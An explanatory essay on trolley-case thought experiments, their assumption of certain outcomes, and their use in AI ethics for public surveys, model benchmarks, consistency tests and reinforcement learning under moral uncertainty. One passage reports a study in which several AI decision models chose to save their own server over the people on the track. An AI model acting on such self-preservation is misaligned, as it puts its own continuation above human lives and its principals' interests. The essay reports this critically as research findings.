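# Thought Experiments in Machine Ethics and Their Fit to Uncertain, Distributed Outcomes

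## The trolley problem and what it holds fixed

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when someone may cause one death to prevent several. In the imagined cases that make up the problem, many about a runaway tram or trolley, a person must choose between two actions and knows exactly who will die under each. The philosopher Philippa Foot wrote the first case in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson took up the cases in the 1970s and named the problem. Philosophers have since applied the cases to medical ethics and the ethics of war, psychologists use them to study moral judgment, and writers on AI ethics apply them to self-driving cars and language models.

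A trolley case, in the broad sense, is any imagined choice between a few actions whose harmful results the author states in advance and treats as certain. Stoner and Swartwood, replying to a critic of the method, prefer the term "fanciful examples" because so many of the cases have nothing to do with trolleys. They have a point, but the older name has stuck. The author stipulates statements such as "five will die", and the reader may not question them, so a reader who proposes shouting a warning to the workmen is no longer discussing the same case.

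### Foot's driver and Foot's judge

Foot (1967) gives the tram only a few lines in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, an essay written to test a principle that Catholic writers relied on. The doctrine of double effect holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to aim at that harm, either as a goal or as a means. Its defenders used it to permit a hysterectomy that kills the fetus but forbid an operation that saves the mother by crushing the child's skull.

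Foot granted that the doctrine of double effect seemed to explain judgments that its opponents could not, and she compared two cases to show why. In one, rioters hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who did it, and can save the five only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the other, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on the first track and one man on the second, and the tram will certainly kill anyone on the track it enters. Each case trades one life for five. Foot thought we would say "without hesitation" that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most of us would be appalled at the framing. Corruption of justice does not explain the difference, because we would still be horrified if a private citizen killed the innocent man and passed him off as the criminal.

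Defenders of double effect answer that the driver foresees a death, whereas the judge aims at one. Foot had once found this conclusive, but by 1967 she preferred an explanation based on the distinction between negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, and positive duties, which are duties to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so two negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure one man to help five others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to help.

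Foot tests the explanations against a pair of cases that only one of them can tell apart. In the first, doctors can save five patients by manufacturing a certain gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom they cannot move. In the second, doctors withhold a scarce drug from a patient who needs all of it and divide it among five who need a fifth each. Double effect gives no reason to treat the cases differently, because the one patient's death is a side effect in both. Yet making the gas seems wrong and dividing the drug seems right. Foot's distinction fits both judgments, because making the gas injures one person to help others, while dividing the drug only helps some people and not others.

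Elizabeth Anscombe objected even to the easier case, the doctor's choice between saving one patient and saving five with a scarce drug. In a reply printed directly after Foot's essay, she argued that a doctor who gives the whole dose to the single patient wrongs nobody. The five could complain if the drug went to waste, but it went to someone who needed it. Anscombe accepted that the larger number is a perfectly good reason for helping the five, but denied that a doctor who ignores that reason acts badly. The importance of the number of lives saved, which seems to decide these cases, was therefore disputed from the time they were first published.

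### Transplant, the bystander and the footbridge

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced Foot's judge with a surgeon. In Transplant, five patients will die today without new organs. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him to give up his organs, and he declines. Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not take the organs anyway, but that the tram driver may turn the tram.

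Foot could reply that the surgeon must choose between killing one person and letting five die, while the driver must choose between killing one and killing five. Thomson challenges this reply with her next case, Bystander at the Switch, in which the driver has fainted and someone beside the track can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto the side track. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody, so the bystander, like the surgeon, must choose between killing one and letting five die. Thomson judged that the bystander may throw the switch. If so, killing one is not always worse than letting five die.

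Perhaps the surgeon's fault is that he uses the young man. Thomson tested this idea by imagining that the one person vanishes just before the agent acts, and asking whether the agent can still save the five. The surgeon cannot, but the bystander can still turn the trolley, now without killing anyone. Thomson then changed the case so that the side track rejoins the main one. In this loop variant, the trolley would come back and hit the five from the other side, except that the man on the side track is heavy enough for his body to stop it, so the bystander does need him. Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference. She concluded that the bystander may still turn the trolley, and that "using a person" cannot be the whole explanation either.

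In the last of the standard cases, the trolley is heading for five workmen, and the only way to stop it is to drop something very heavy in its path. A very fat man is leaning over the railing of a footbridge above the track. Nobody Thomson asked thought it permissible to push him.

| Case | If the agent does nothing | Does the rescue need the one person? | Foot's or Thomson's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
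| Tram driver | He kills five | No | May act |
| Judge | He lets five die | Yes | May not |
| Lethal gas | The doctors let five die | No | May not |
| Transplant | The surgeon lets five die | Yes | May not |
| Bystander | The bystander lets five die | No | May act |
| Loop | The bystander lets five die | Yes | May act |
| Footbridge | The agent lets five die | Yes | May not |

The two middle columns show the distinctions philosophers use most often: killing versus letting die, and harm as a means versus harm as a side effect. These distinctions do not predict the verdicts, even together. Transplant and Loop match in both columns but get opposite verdicts, and so do the bystander and gas cases.

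Thomson's own proposal was based on where the danger comes from. The bystander makes an existing threat fall on fewer people, and turning a trolley does not in itself infringe anyone's rights. The surgeon creates a new threat to a man who was in no danger. The person on the footbridge redirects an existing threat, but by shoving someone, which infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. This sorts the cases correctly, though Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why morality should contain such an exemption. She later gave up one of the verdicts on which the proposal rests, denying that the bystander may throw the switch at all, as Lillehammer recounts in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*. Frances Kamm's Tanner Lectures, on who turns the trolley and how, discuss this change of mind. If the later Thomson is right, the distinction between killing and letting die may be enough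 to explain the cases, and the puzzle about the bystander disappears.

### Why it takes two cases

The academic trolley problem, as Lillehammer points out, arises only when two cases with the same harms on each side receive different verdicts. People often introduce it as a single tragic choice between five people on one track and one on the other, but a single case with an agreed answer is not a puzzle. When most people judge two cases differently even though both end with one dead and five alive, the number of dead cannot explain the difference.

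The surgeon case is a problem for consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good or bad its results are. A consequentialist must either accept that the surgeon may operate or find some further bad result that the case has left out, such as patients who stop going for check-ups. Deontology is the view that duties and rights limit what people may do even in pursuit of the best result. Most deontologists accept some constraint, meaning a moral bar on an act such as killing even when it would prevent more acts of the same kind. The driver and the bystander are a problem for them, because both seem to break the constraint and yet people approve of what they do. On Lillehammer's account, Kamm's version of the problem is addressed specifically to deontologists and concerns the exact form of the constraint on harming people who threaten nobody, if there is one.

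The stipulations in this comparison fix the outcomes so that readers cannot refuse to act because they doubt the act would work. If the footbridge case left open whether a human body can stop a trolley, a reader could refuse to push because the push would probably fail, and that refusal would not be evidence about constraints.

Foot knew that her tram case left out the uncertainty of real life. She remarked that the man on the side track might in reality find a foothold on the tunnel wall and cling on while the tram went by, and the driver would not then climb down and brain him with a crowbar. The judge, however, needs the innocent man dead, and if the hanging fails he must find another way to kill him. Aiming at a death therefore usually makes it much more certain than merely foreseeing it does, and that alone could be why aiming seems worse. Foot set the uncertainty aside because she wanted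 to know whether the aim matters in itself. Nearly fifty years later, Nye (2014) took up much the same question in *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*, asking whether there is an intrinsic moral difference between attacking someone and harming her as a side effect, once we discount the very different probabilities of harm and benefit that such acts tend to carry. Treating the outcomes as certain makes the question answerable, but it also removes a feature that may well have shaped our reactions.

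### Fried's list

"Trolley problem" is also used more loosely for a whole style of moral argument that works through small, closed cases. The legal scholar Barbara Fried used the term this way in *What does matter?* (2012), where she listed what the cases have in common to argue that principles drawn from them cannot guide ordinary risky conduct. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022), the computer scientist Singh restated her list for readers in AI and included a short causal chain between the decision and the harm. Together, the two versions give six assumptions. The last column names the sections that relax each one.

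| Assumption | In the tram driver's case | Relaxed in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is an individual | One driver, and no tram company | Harm that builds up from many choices and many agents |
| There is a single decision | He steers once | Harm that builds up from many choices and many agents |
| The causal chain is short | The tram hits whoever is on the track | Harm that builds up from many choices and many agents; Outcomes that nobody can list or give a probability |
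| The consequences are certain | Anyone on the chosen track dies | Moral constraints when harm is only probable; How people and language models judge cases with uncertain outcomes; Outcomes that nobody can list or give a probability |
| The victims are identifiable and nearby | Six particular men on the line ahead | When nobody knows who will be harmed |
| Nobody asks whether the answer scales up | No one needs a rule for every tram in the country | Dividing small risks among road users |

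Scaling up is probably the least obvious of these. Fried complains that readers settle the immediate dilemma without considering whether the same principle would still work across many cases, or in a case involving many people. In Stanford Law School's *On Trolley Cars, Blame, and Other Diversions*, she points out that anyone who drives has some chance of hitting a cyclist, at any speed limit. A principle that forbids harming one person to benefit many seems admirable in the footbridge case, but it might rule out driving altogether if applied to every journey.

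The assumptions also depend on one another. Because the consequences are certain, the victims are identifiable, and the agent knows before acting how things will turn out for each person, which people normally learn only afterwards. *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried's companion article of the same year, describes this as the typical set-up of such hypotheticals and doubts that real people are ever in that position when they commit themselves to a principle. Relaxing the assumption of certainty will therefore often make the victims harder to identify, but it doesn't have to. A known patient can face an unknown risk, and a factory can be certain to injure someone without anyone being able to say whom.

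Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, adds that the options usually divide neatly into an act and an omission, and that the burden of rescue looks manageable only because the case is considered in isolation. Hicks (2017), in *Problems with Trolley Problems*, includes among the assumptions that the available actions form a fixed list, that the agent cannot revise the choice as events unfold, and that the values of any two outcomes are comparable. The fixed list matters a good deal because a tram driver with two tracks cannot slow down, call for help or wait for more information, which are the first things a sensible person would try in most real decisions under uncertainty.

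### Certainty, risk and deep uncertainty

An author who drops the stipulation of certainty must replace it with either risk or deep uncertainty. Under risk, the agent can list the possible outcomes and knows or can estimate the probability of each. For example, the man on the side track might have one chance in ten of reaching Foot's foothold. Under deep uncertainty, the agent cannot fix the probabilities precisely or cannot list all the possible outcomes. The driver might not know whether the tunnel wall has footholds, or where the side track goes after the bend. Adapting a thought experiment by adding probabilities accounts for risk but not for deep uncertainty.

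There is a standard tool for risk, and the philosopher Frank Jackson introduced its best-known illustration in 1991. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* works through the case. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the condition without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

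The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. In symbols, if action *a* may lead to outcomes *o*, then

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* given *a*) × V(*o*).

Let a perfect cure be worth +100, a partial cure +90 and the patient's death −100, and let B and C be equally likely to be the cure. Then:

- Drug A: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 90 = 90
- Drug B: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0
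- Drug C: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 100 = 0

(The calculation for drug A treats "very probably" as certain, which doesn't change the result.) Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows it isn't the best drug. Drugs B and C each have an even chance of being the best choice, and one of them would certainly do better than A. The example therefore refutes the tempting rule that an uncertain person should do whatever is most likely to be best.

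Jill's case separates two senses of "ought." Given all the facts, she ought to prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure. Given what she knows, she ought to prescribe A, and we would blame her for gambling on B even if the patient recovered. The driver and the bystander know all the relevant facts, so for them the two senses agree. This may be the most important distinction that certainty hides. We cannot tell from a verdict about a trolley case whether it concerns what would in fact be best or what it makes sense to do on the evidence, and the difference matters once the evidence is incomplete.

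The result also depends more on the chosen values than it seems to. With the numbers above, B scores higher than A once Jill is more than 95 percent sure that B is the cure, which is a strangely low threshold for risking someone's death to cure a rash. If death counts as −10,000 instead, she must be about 99.9 percent sure. The formula requires a value for death but doesn't determine which value is right.

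Using the formula does not make someone a consequentialist either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the numbers, or utilities, as measures of how much reason there is to bring about an outcome, and an "outcome" can include the act itself and who performs it. A deontologist could in principle give "I killed him" its own very large negative utility. It is harder to say whether a moral constraint can be represented this way. A rule that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, even to save more people, gives no obvious guidance about an act with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone.

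Probabilities can reverse even the easiest verdict in the trolley problem. Suppose the man on the side track will certainly die if the driver turns, while each of the five on the main track has only a 15 percent chance of being killed if the driver goes straight. Going straight causes 0.75 expected deaths and turning causes one, so a driver who wants to minimise expected deaths should go straight. The driver needs at least a rough estimate of the danger to make this calculation.

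## Four uses of moral cases in AI ethics

Writers on AI ethics use moral cases for four purposes: to test a principle against a judgment, to survey the public, to score a machine and to train one. The same case about a runaway vehicle can be used for all four, but a case that suits one purpose often doesn't suit the others, because each requires something different from the case.

### Testing a principle against a judgment

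Foot and Thomson wrote their cases to test moral principles. If a principle implies a verdict that readers reject, they have reason to doubt either the principle or their own judgment. The case has to include enough detail for the principle to imply a verdict, and it should differ from the case it is paired with only in the feature being tested. It doesn't have to be realistic or common. Geoff Keeling has this use in mind when he defends trolley cases for self-driving cars.

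LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, states the result of such a test as a conditional: if your judgments about the cases are roughly these, then this principle explains why. On this account, a reader with different judgments has made no mistake, and the explanation doesn't apply to that reader. Many moral philosophers would claim more, because they treat a firm and widely shared judgment as evidence that the principle that explains it is true.

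### Surveying the public

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes an online game that has become the best-known survey of this kind. A self-driving car is about to crash, and the player chooses whether it stays on course or swerves. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). Each session has 13 accidents. Across sessions, the accidents vary in nine factors: species (humans or pets), number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether saving them requires a swerve. Players in 233 countries, dependencies and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

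A survey like this needs many short cases that people can answer quickly, with the factors mixed in different combinations. The researchers can then estimate how much each factor changes the probability that players spare a group, averaged over the other factors. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing elderly ones, so when one group was young and the other old, players saved the young about three times in four. The other two strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Players had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status.

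Awad and colleagues sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 players into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and its players had a much weaker preference for saving the young. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places under French influence. Its players had a stronger preference for saving the young than players elsewhere, strongly favoured women and fit people, and had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. Players from individualistic cultures more strongly preferred to save the larger number, and players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers.

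These players found the site and chose to play, so they were not a random sample. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the more its players' preferences differed from those of American players, with a correlation of 0.49. Awad and colleagues count this in favour of the results. The correlation suggests that the game captures real cultural differences, but it doesn't make the players representative of their countries.

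Awad and colleagues do not say that carmakers should simply adopt the majority's preferences. They note that a German ethics commission's 2017 rules for automated driving prohibit any distinction by age, and they conclude that policymakers who side with the commission will have to explain their choice. But LaCroix recounts that three of the researchers soon helped propose a voting-based system that would use the Moral Machine data to automate ethical decisions.

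Jaques, in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that turning the answers into rules is a mistake because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." A driver who swerves away from a child and hits an elderly person makes one choice, while a manufacturer who programs that preference applies it in all its cars. Jaques imagines a supermarket car park in which every car follows the rule. Children run about safely because the cars veer away from them, but the elderly can no longer go shopping. If cars mounted the pavement to avoid people in the road, it would make sense for everyone to walk in the road. A rule that spared only lawful pedestrians would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking. Fried's complaint that readers never ask whether an answer scales up applies fully to the Moral Machine.

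The car park is itself an imagined case with a stipulated outcome, which Jaques uses to test a principle. The objection is therefore to treating a single encounter as the whole question, not to thought experiments in general. The example also exaggerates, because cars would mow down the elderly only if they constantly had to choose between hitting a child and hitting someone else. If such choices are rare, the rule would slightly increase the risk to every elderly pedestrian, which may well be unfair but is much less obviously monstrous.

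Jaques also objects to the forced choice. Players who know only that one potential victim is fit and the other is large can answer at random or from prejudice, with little else to go on. Jaques thinks the format guarantees wrong answers, which goes too far, since the same game also produced the preference for saving more lives. But for fitness and social status, it is hard to see what the answers could have measured besides random choice or prejudice. Thinking about policy also adds options that the forced choice excludes, such as guardrails, better-placed crossings and clearer sightlines.

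The game's data also cannot show how people want cars to divide risk among road users, and this limitation matters more for uncertain harm. Awad and colleagues themselves say that harm on the road is more often possible than inevitable, and that cars will have to divide the risk of it. A player who saves a child from certain death has not said how much extra danger to an elderly pedestrian would be acceptable to make the child slightly safer.

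### Scoring a machine

A benchmark, as LaCroix uses the term, is a dataset together with a metric of performance on a task. For image classification, the metric might be the share of photographs that a program labels correctly, which requires knowing the correct labels. Researchers who score moral judgment therefore need an answer key, and the Moral Machine provides one with its players' average preferences.

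Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, used it to score 75 configurations of language models, ranging from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Each model judged up to 10,000 accidents in the Moral Machine format. Takemoto computed the model's nine preferences as the original researchers had done for people, and measured the distance between the two sets:

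D = √ Σ (*m*ₖ − *h*ₖ)²

where *m*ₖ is the model's preference on factor *k* and *h*ₖ is the human average. The distance fell roughly in proportion to S^(−0.10), where S is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger was about 21 percent closer to the human averages. By the same formula, halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger. The fit is loose, with size accounting for half of the variation, and Takemoto had to use estimates for the size of proprietary models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to the human averages, especially the smaller ones.

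Takemoto calls this closeness "alignment" and recommends it as a guide to which models are reliable enough to deploy. But the human averages include the players' preferences for fit people and people of high status. Other things being equal, a model that ignored fitness and status would score worse than one that shared the players' prejudices exactly. A single worldwide average also hides the regional differences. Takemoto defends the Moral Machine as suited to questions on which reasonable people disagree, because it records how strong each preference is and doesn't label one answer correct. That is true of the survey, but scoring models by their distance from the average treats the average as the correct answer.

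LaCroix had already objected to this whole way of scoring machines. The argument runs as follows:

1. Moral dilemmas exist to expose what makes a moral difference. Philosophers alter a case until people's judgments change, and then look for the feature responsible.
2. A dilemma has no agreed right answer, because its author designed it to be hard.
3. A benchmark needs right answers with which to compare the machine's output.
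4. Researchers fill the gap with survey answers, so the score measures how closely the machine agrees with people on average.
5. The fact that most people would choose something does not make it right.

Agreement with a survey therefore cannot certify a machine as ethical. LaCroix calls trying to do so a category mistake, and worries that companies will advertise a car as ethical because it did well on a set of trolley cases. An anti-realist, who denies that there are objective moral facts, might answer that public opinion is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts this but considers it beside the point. Researchers who measure social acceptability should say that this is what they measure, and too often they present the result as something more.

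The second premise is the weakest. Nobody Thomson asked thought it permissible to push the man off the footbridge, and LaCroix cites surveys in which a vast majority would pull the switch. People can agree on a verdict while disagreeing about why it is right, and the trolley problem persists because of that disagreement. The agreed verdicts in some cases could therefore serve as something like an answer key.

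This does not justify using the cases for certification, however. Madur (2026) points out in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* that philosophers have discussed the standard cases so often that the accepted answers are almost certainly in the models' training data. Agreement with people on the basic cases is also a poor guide to agreement on other cases. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 22 models while varying the emotional pull of a situation, the closeness of the people involved and the emphasis on consequences. Nearly all the models changed their judgments with the context, but those that matched people on the original case did not necessarily change their judgments as people did.

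### Tests that need no answer key

The best reply to LaCroix is to stop using moral cases for certification and use them to test consistency. If a model's verdict changes with the race of the victim or the phrasing of the question, something is wrong whichever verdict is right. A tester therefore needs only two versions of a case that should receive the same answer. Foot looked for the difference between cases that explains a change in judgment. The tester reverses her method by introducing a difference that should not affect the judgment. Several tests from 2026 can be read this way. Those below keep the classic form, in which outcomes are certain, although others add probabilities, more options or repeated rounds.

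Madur gave 100 scenarios to five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B), each in an instant mode and in a thinking mode that reasons before answering. Madur marked no answer as correct. In ten of the base scenarios, Madur varied attributes such as nationality, race or age and checked whether the verdict stayed the same. DeepSeek's verdicts were inconsistent in three of the ten in instant mode and in one in thinking mode. GPT-5.5 and Qwen went from two to one, and Claude and Gemini stayed at one. The reduction was at most two scenarios per model, though Madur calls it substantial.

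Thinking changed the verdict in only 1 to 9 percent of scenarios, depending on the model. Agreement between models barely moved, from 0.78 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The models disagreed on 21 scenarios, including footbridge variants and torture to find a ticking bomb. On those, agreement rose from close to chance in instant mode (0.08) to 0.23 with thinking, though the sample is too small to rule out no improvement. The models also did very different amounts of thinking, with Claude averaging 33 tokens of reasoning per answer and Qwen 2,639.

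Rewording a scenario made little difference in Madur's test, where every model gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten reworded pairs. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, seems to find the opposite. He put the lever and footbridge cases to four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, with 100 requests for each wording. When he only named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o said yes 14 percent of the time. It said yes every time when he described the case in full, and 99 percent of the time when he asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. Most of the answers that weren't yes were refusals or evasions, and few were a plain no. Partly because GPT-4o said yes so seldom, an earlier study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had suggested that reasoning makes models more utilitarian.

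Two of Himmelreich's other results are a bigger problem for scoring models. GPT-4o's rate of yes answers fell from 30 percent to 14 percent in nine days, although the prompt and the model's version number stayed the same. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" to the lever question even in a version that swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". Himmelreich also doubts that a yes measures utilitarianism at all, since in human subjects willingness to sacrifice one person can be associated with egocentric or antisocial attitudes.

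The two studies can be reconciled because Madur reworded the scenario but always asked for the verdict in the same format, whereas Himmelreich changed the question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) compared both kinds of change by varying how it presented the same conflicts to four models. Superficial edits had little effect, telling the story from another point of view had a large effect, and changing how the model had to give its verdict reversed the most verdicts. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) reports that many models change their position on a dilemma when it is reworded without changing its content. A percentage obtained from one form of question is therefore not a stable property of the model.

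A forced choice can also hide hesitation. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) reports on a study in which several patients needed the only available kidney. The language models weighted the patients' attributes quite differently from people and, unlike people, rarely expressed indecision. Models are not always so decisive. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected one response to each of 31 trolley prompts, and 11 responses contained no definite recommendation. Of the rest, 19 favoured intervening and one did not.

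LaCroix's second premise fails completely for some cases, because hardly anyone disputes the answer. *Jev Meets the Trolley Problem* (Landes, 2026) tested 14 decision models, a new type of model that outputs a choice with a probability attached instead of text. In the test, a trolley is heading for a group of people, and the switch would send it into the model's own server. The case had 48 versions, combining 24 wordings with two orders of description. With twenty people on the track, one model, Jev, saved its server instead of the people in 16 versions. Eight of the other 13 models did so more often, one of them in 47 versions, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and one other model never did.

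These are errors on any plausible moral view, but it is less clear what kind of error they are. Keeping the server also means leaving the switch alone, so the count alone cannot distinguish a preference for the server from a tendency towards inaction. Wording also had a large effect. With five people on the track, Jev's average score for pulling the switch was 0.69 in one version and 0.39 in another, on either side of the 0.5 threshold that decides the choice. When the server stood on a footbridge, Jev pushed it off to save five people in 40 of 48 versions, a higher rate than when it could pull the switch to save 20. These results look more like sensitivity to the set-up than a settled policy of self-preservation. Landes calls the counts descriptive and does not rank the models by them.

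There is one more way to obtain an answer key, which is to stipulate the moral theory as well. LaCroix concedes that dilemmas could validate a machine if we had already settled which theory is correct. Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, do this by decree. They gave 90 dilemmas to ten small and medium-sized models, first without guidance and then with a list of rules in strict order of priority. One list puts minimising harm to humans first, while another puts a ban on direct physical harm to humans ahead of it. The score gives the lowest rule a weight of 1 and each higher rule the weight

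*w*ᵢ₋₁ = (*w*ᵢ + … + *w*ₖ + 1) / β

where *k* is the number of rules and β is the smallest difference that the score registers. With two rules and β = 0.1, the weights are 20 and 1. The smallest measurable improvement on a higher rule thus outweighs any change on all the lower ones.

All ten models pulled the switch in over 90 percent of runs. When the same rescue required a push, nine of the ten did nothing in more than half of the runs, even under lists that required it. Depending on the model, 14 to 27 percent of all combinations of dilemma and list ended in the wrong action both with the list and without it. Singh and colleagues also conclude that nine of the ten models avoid direct harm by default. Unlike the result for pushing, this finding depends on comparing scores across different lists. That makes it shakier, because they warn that such scores are not comparable.

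Singh and colleagues count it as a failure of control when a model refuses an instruction to push the man off the footbridge, though they don't want users to be able to override safety behaviour at will. Someone who shares the usual view that pushing him is wrong may find the refusal reassuring. The test measures whether a model follows a stated order of priorities, but it doesn't show what that order should be.

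### Training an agent under moral uncertainty

Training is the most demanding use of a moral case. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, so the designer must put a number on every action in every situation the agent can reach. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) presents trolley cases built as small grid worlds for this purpose. At each step, the trolley moves one square to the right, towards a group of people whose number varies between episodes. If the agent is standing on the switch when the trolley reaches the fork, the trolley turns and hits one bystander instead. In other versions, the agent can push a large man onto the track, sometimes only after lying to a guard.

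The agent does not know which moral theory is right. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty of this kind, as distinct from uncertainty about what will happen, and Ecoffet and Lehman represent it by dividing the agent's credence, or degree of belief, between utilitarianism and a simple form of deontology. Each theory assigns every action a number called its choice-worthiness. Utilitarianism gives −1 for hitting the bystander and −X for hitting the X people. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, so it gives −1 for switching and 0 for doing nothing. The obvious way to combine them is to maximise expected choice-worthiness:

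EC(*a*) = Σ Cᵢ × Wᵢ(*a*)

where Cᵢ is the agent's credence in theory *i* and Wᵢ(*a*) is the choice-worthiness of action *a* according to that theory.

Suppose X is 5 and the agent's credence in utilitarianism is *c*. Switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5*c*, so the agent should switch if *c* is above 0.2. If we multiply all the deontological scores by ten, the theory still ranks the actions the same way, but the agent should now switch only if *c* is above about 0.71. Neither theory determines which scale is right.

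The formula resembles the expected value formula for Jill's three drugs, with credences in place of probabilities. The resemblance is misleading because all of Jill's possible outcomes have values on one scale, whereas each moral theory has its own. Uncertainty about outcomes and uncertainty about morality also respond to different evidence. Laboratory tests could show which of Jill's drugs is the cure, but no examination of drugs or railway tracks will show whether killing is worse than letting die. Someone can have either uncertainty without the other. Jill is unsure only about the drugs, while an agent at the switch who can see how many people are on each track is unsure only about the morality. An agent with both can deal with them in turn, as in Ecoffet and Lehman's equations, which first average over possible outcomes within each theory and then combine the theories.

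When moral theories share no common scale, Ecoffet and Lehman propose giving each one influence in proportion to the agent's credence in it, regardless of how large the values it assigns are. Their first method, Nash voting, gives each theory a sub-agent with an equal budget of votes, scales the votes by credence, and trains each sub-agent to secure the actions its theory favors. In a single trolley case, both sub-agents use all their votes, so the theory with more credence wins however many people are on the track. If a second trolley case will follow with an unknown number of people at risk, the sub-agents learn to save votes for it, and the number at risk begins to affect which theory wins.

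Nash voting also practically never selects the compromise in another version of the case, where the agent can push the large man, divert the trolley towards two people, or let it hit X people. Utilitarianism ranks pushing first, and the deontological theory ranks doing nothing first. Diverting is the compromise because both theories rank it second, as long as X is more than 2.

The second method, variance voting, rescales each theory's numbers by how widely they are spread. With ten people on the track and equal credence in the two theories, the calculation goes as follows, if we measure the spread over this one decision:

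| | Push the man | Divert towards two | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian value | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontological value | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Utilitarian value, rescaled | 0.83 | 0.58 | −1.41 |
| Deontological value, rescaled | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Average of the rescaled values | −0.27 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

Diverting wins. Ecoffet and Lehman average the spread over all the decisions the agent faces, so the number at risk in any one episode can still affect the result.

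A stranger defect of variance voting is that adding an option neither theory would ever recommend can change the agent's choice. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option to the ordinary switch case, worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to the deontological theory. This increased the spread of utilitarian values far more than that of deontological values, so the utilitarian preference for switching counted for less, and in many situations the agent changed from switching to doing nothing. Some defect of this sort is unavoidable, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any deterministic voting system that ignores irrelevant options and respects unanimous preferences must let one voter decide everything.

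Both methods assume that the theories have no common scale. Ecoffet and Lehman allow that one may exist but be hard to find, in which case researchers could try to infer it from what people say an uncertain agent should do. The reward would then depend on a survey again, so LaCroix's question about what survey answers can establish would also apply to the scale.

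## Whether certain outcomes make trolley cases irrelevant to real machines

Many critics think trolley cases cannot guide the design of real machines, because a real machine can never predict the effects of its actions with certainty. Philosophers still debate this, mainly in connection with self-driving cars. Hoelzer (2025), reviewing Paulo and Kirchmair's book on moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars, warns of recommendations that are disconnected from regulation and engineering.

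The critics stress different points, which combine into one argument:

1. In a trolley case, the agent knows what each action will do.
2. Nearly all accidental harm comes from useful, lawful conduct that carries some risk.
3. Moral reasoning about risk differs in kind from moral reasoning about known outcomes.
4. A self-driving car will almost never face a trolley case, because it will lack either the control to choose a victim or a good reason to do anything except brake.
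5. Driving is a long series of decisions on partial information, whereas a trolley case is a single decision on full information.
6. Cases can guide the design of a machine only if the machine will face cases of that kind.
7. Therefore, trolley cases cannot guide the design of self-driving cars.

Critics seldom state the sixth premise, although the argument depends on it. A critic who gives it up can reach the conclusion only by arguing that reasoning about risk is different in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. If it is, a verdict about a case with known outcomes has no bearing on a risky case, however often either kind of case occurs.

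### Ordinary risk

The second premise comes from Fried, who observes that virtually all harm to others outside the criminal context comes from socially useful conduct. Anyone who reroofs a house or walks onto a crowded bus puts others at some risk, just as drivers do. Nobody wants to ban these activities, so the practical question is how much care to require. Fried treats driving at 50 miles an hour and driving at 65 as two different acts, and expects a theory of permissible harm to provide a way to choose between them.

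Fried argues that the principles philosophers have drawn from trolley cases cannot do this. Some would rule out driving altogether, which was her complaint about the footbridge principle. Others, she says, permit a journey when its benefits justify its risks, which amounts to the cost-benefit analysis these philosophers set out to replace.

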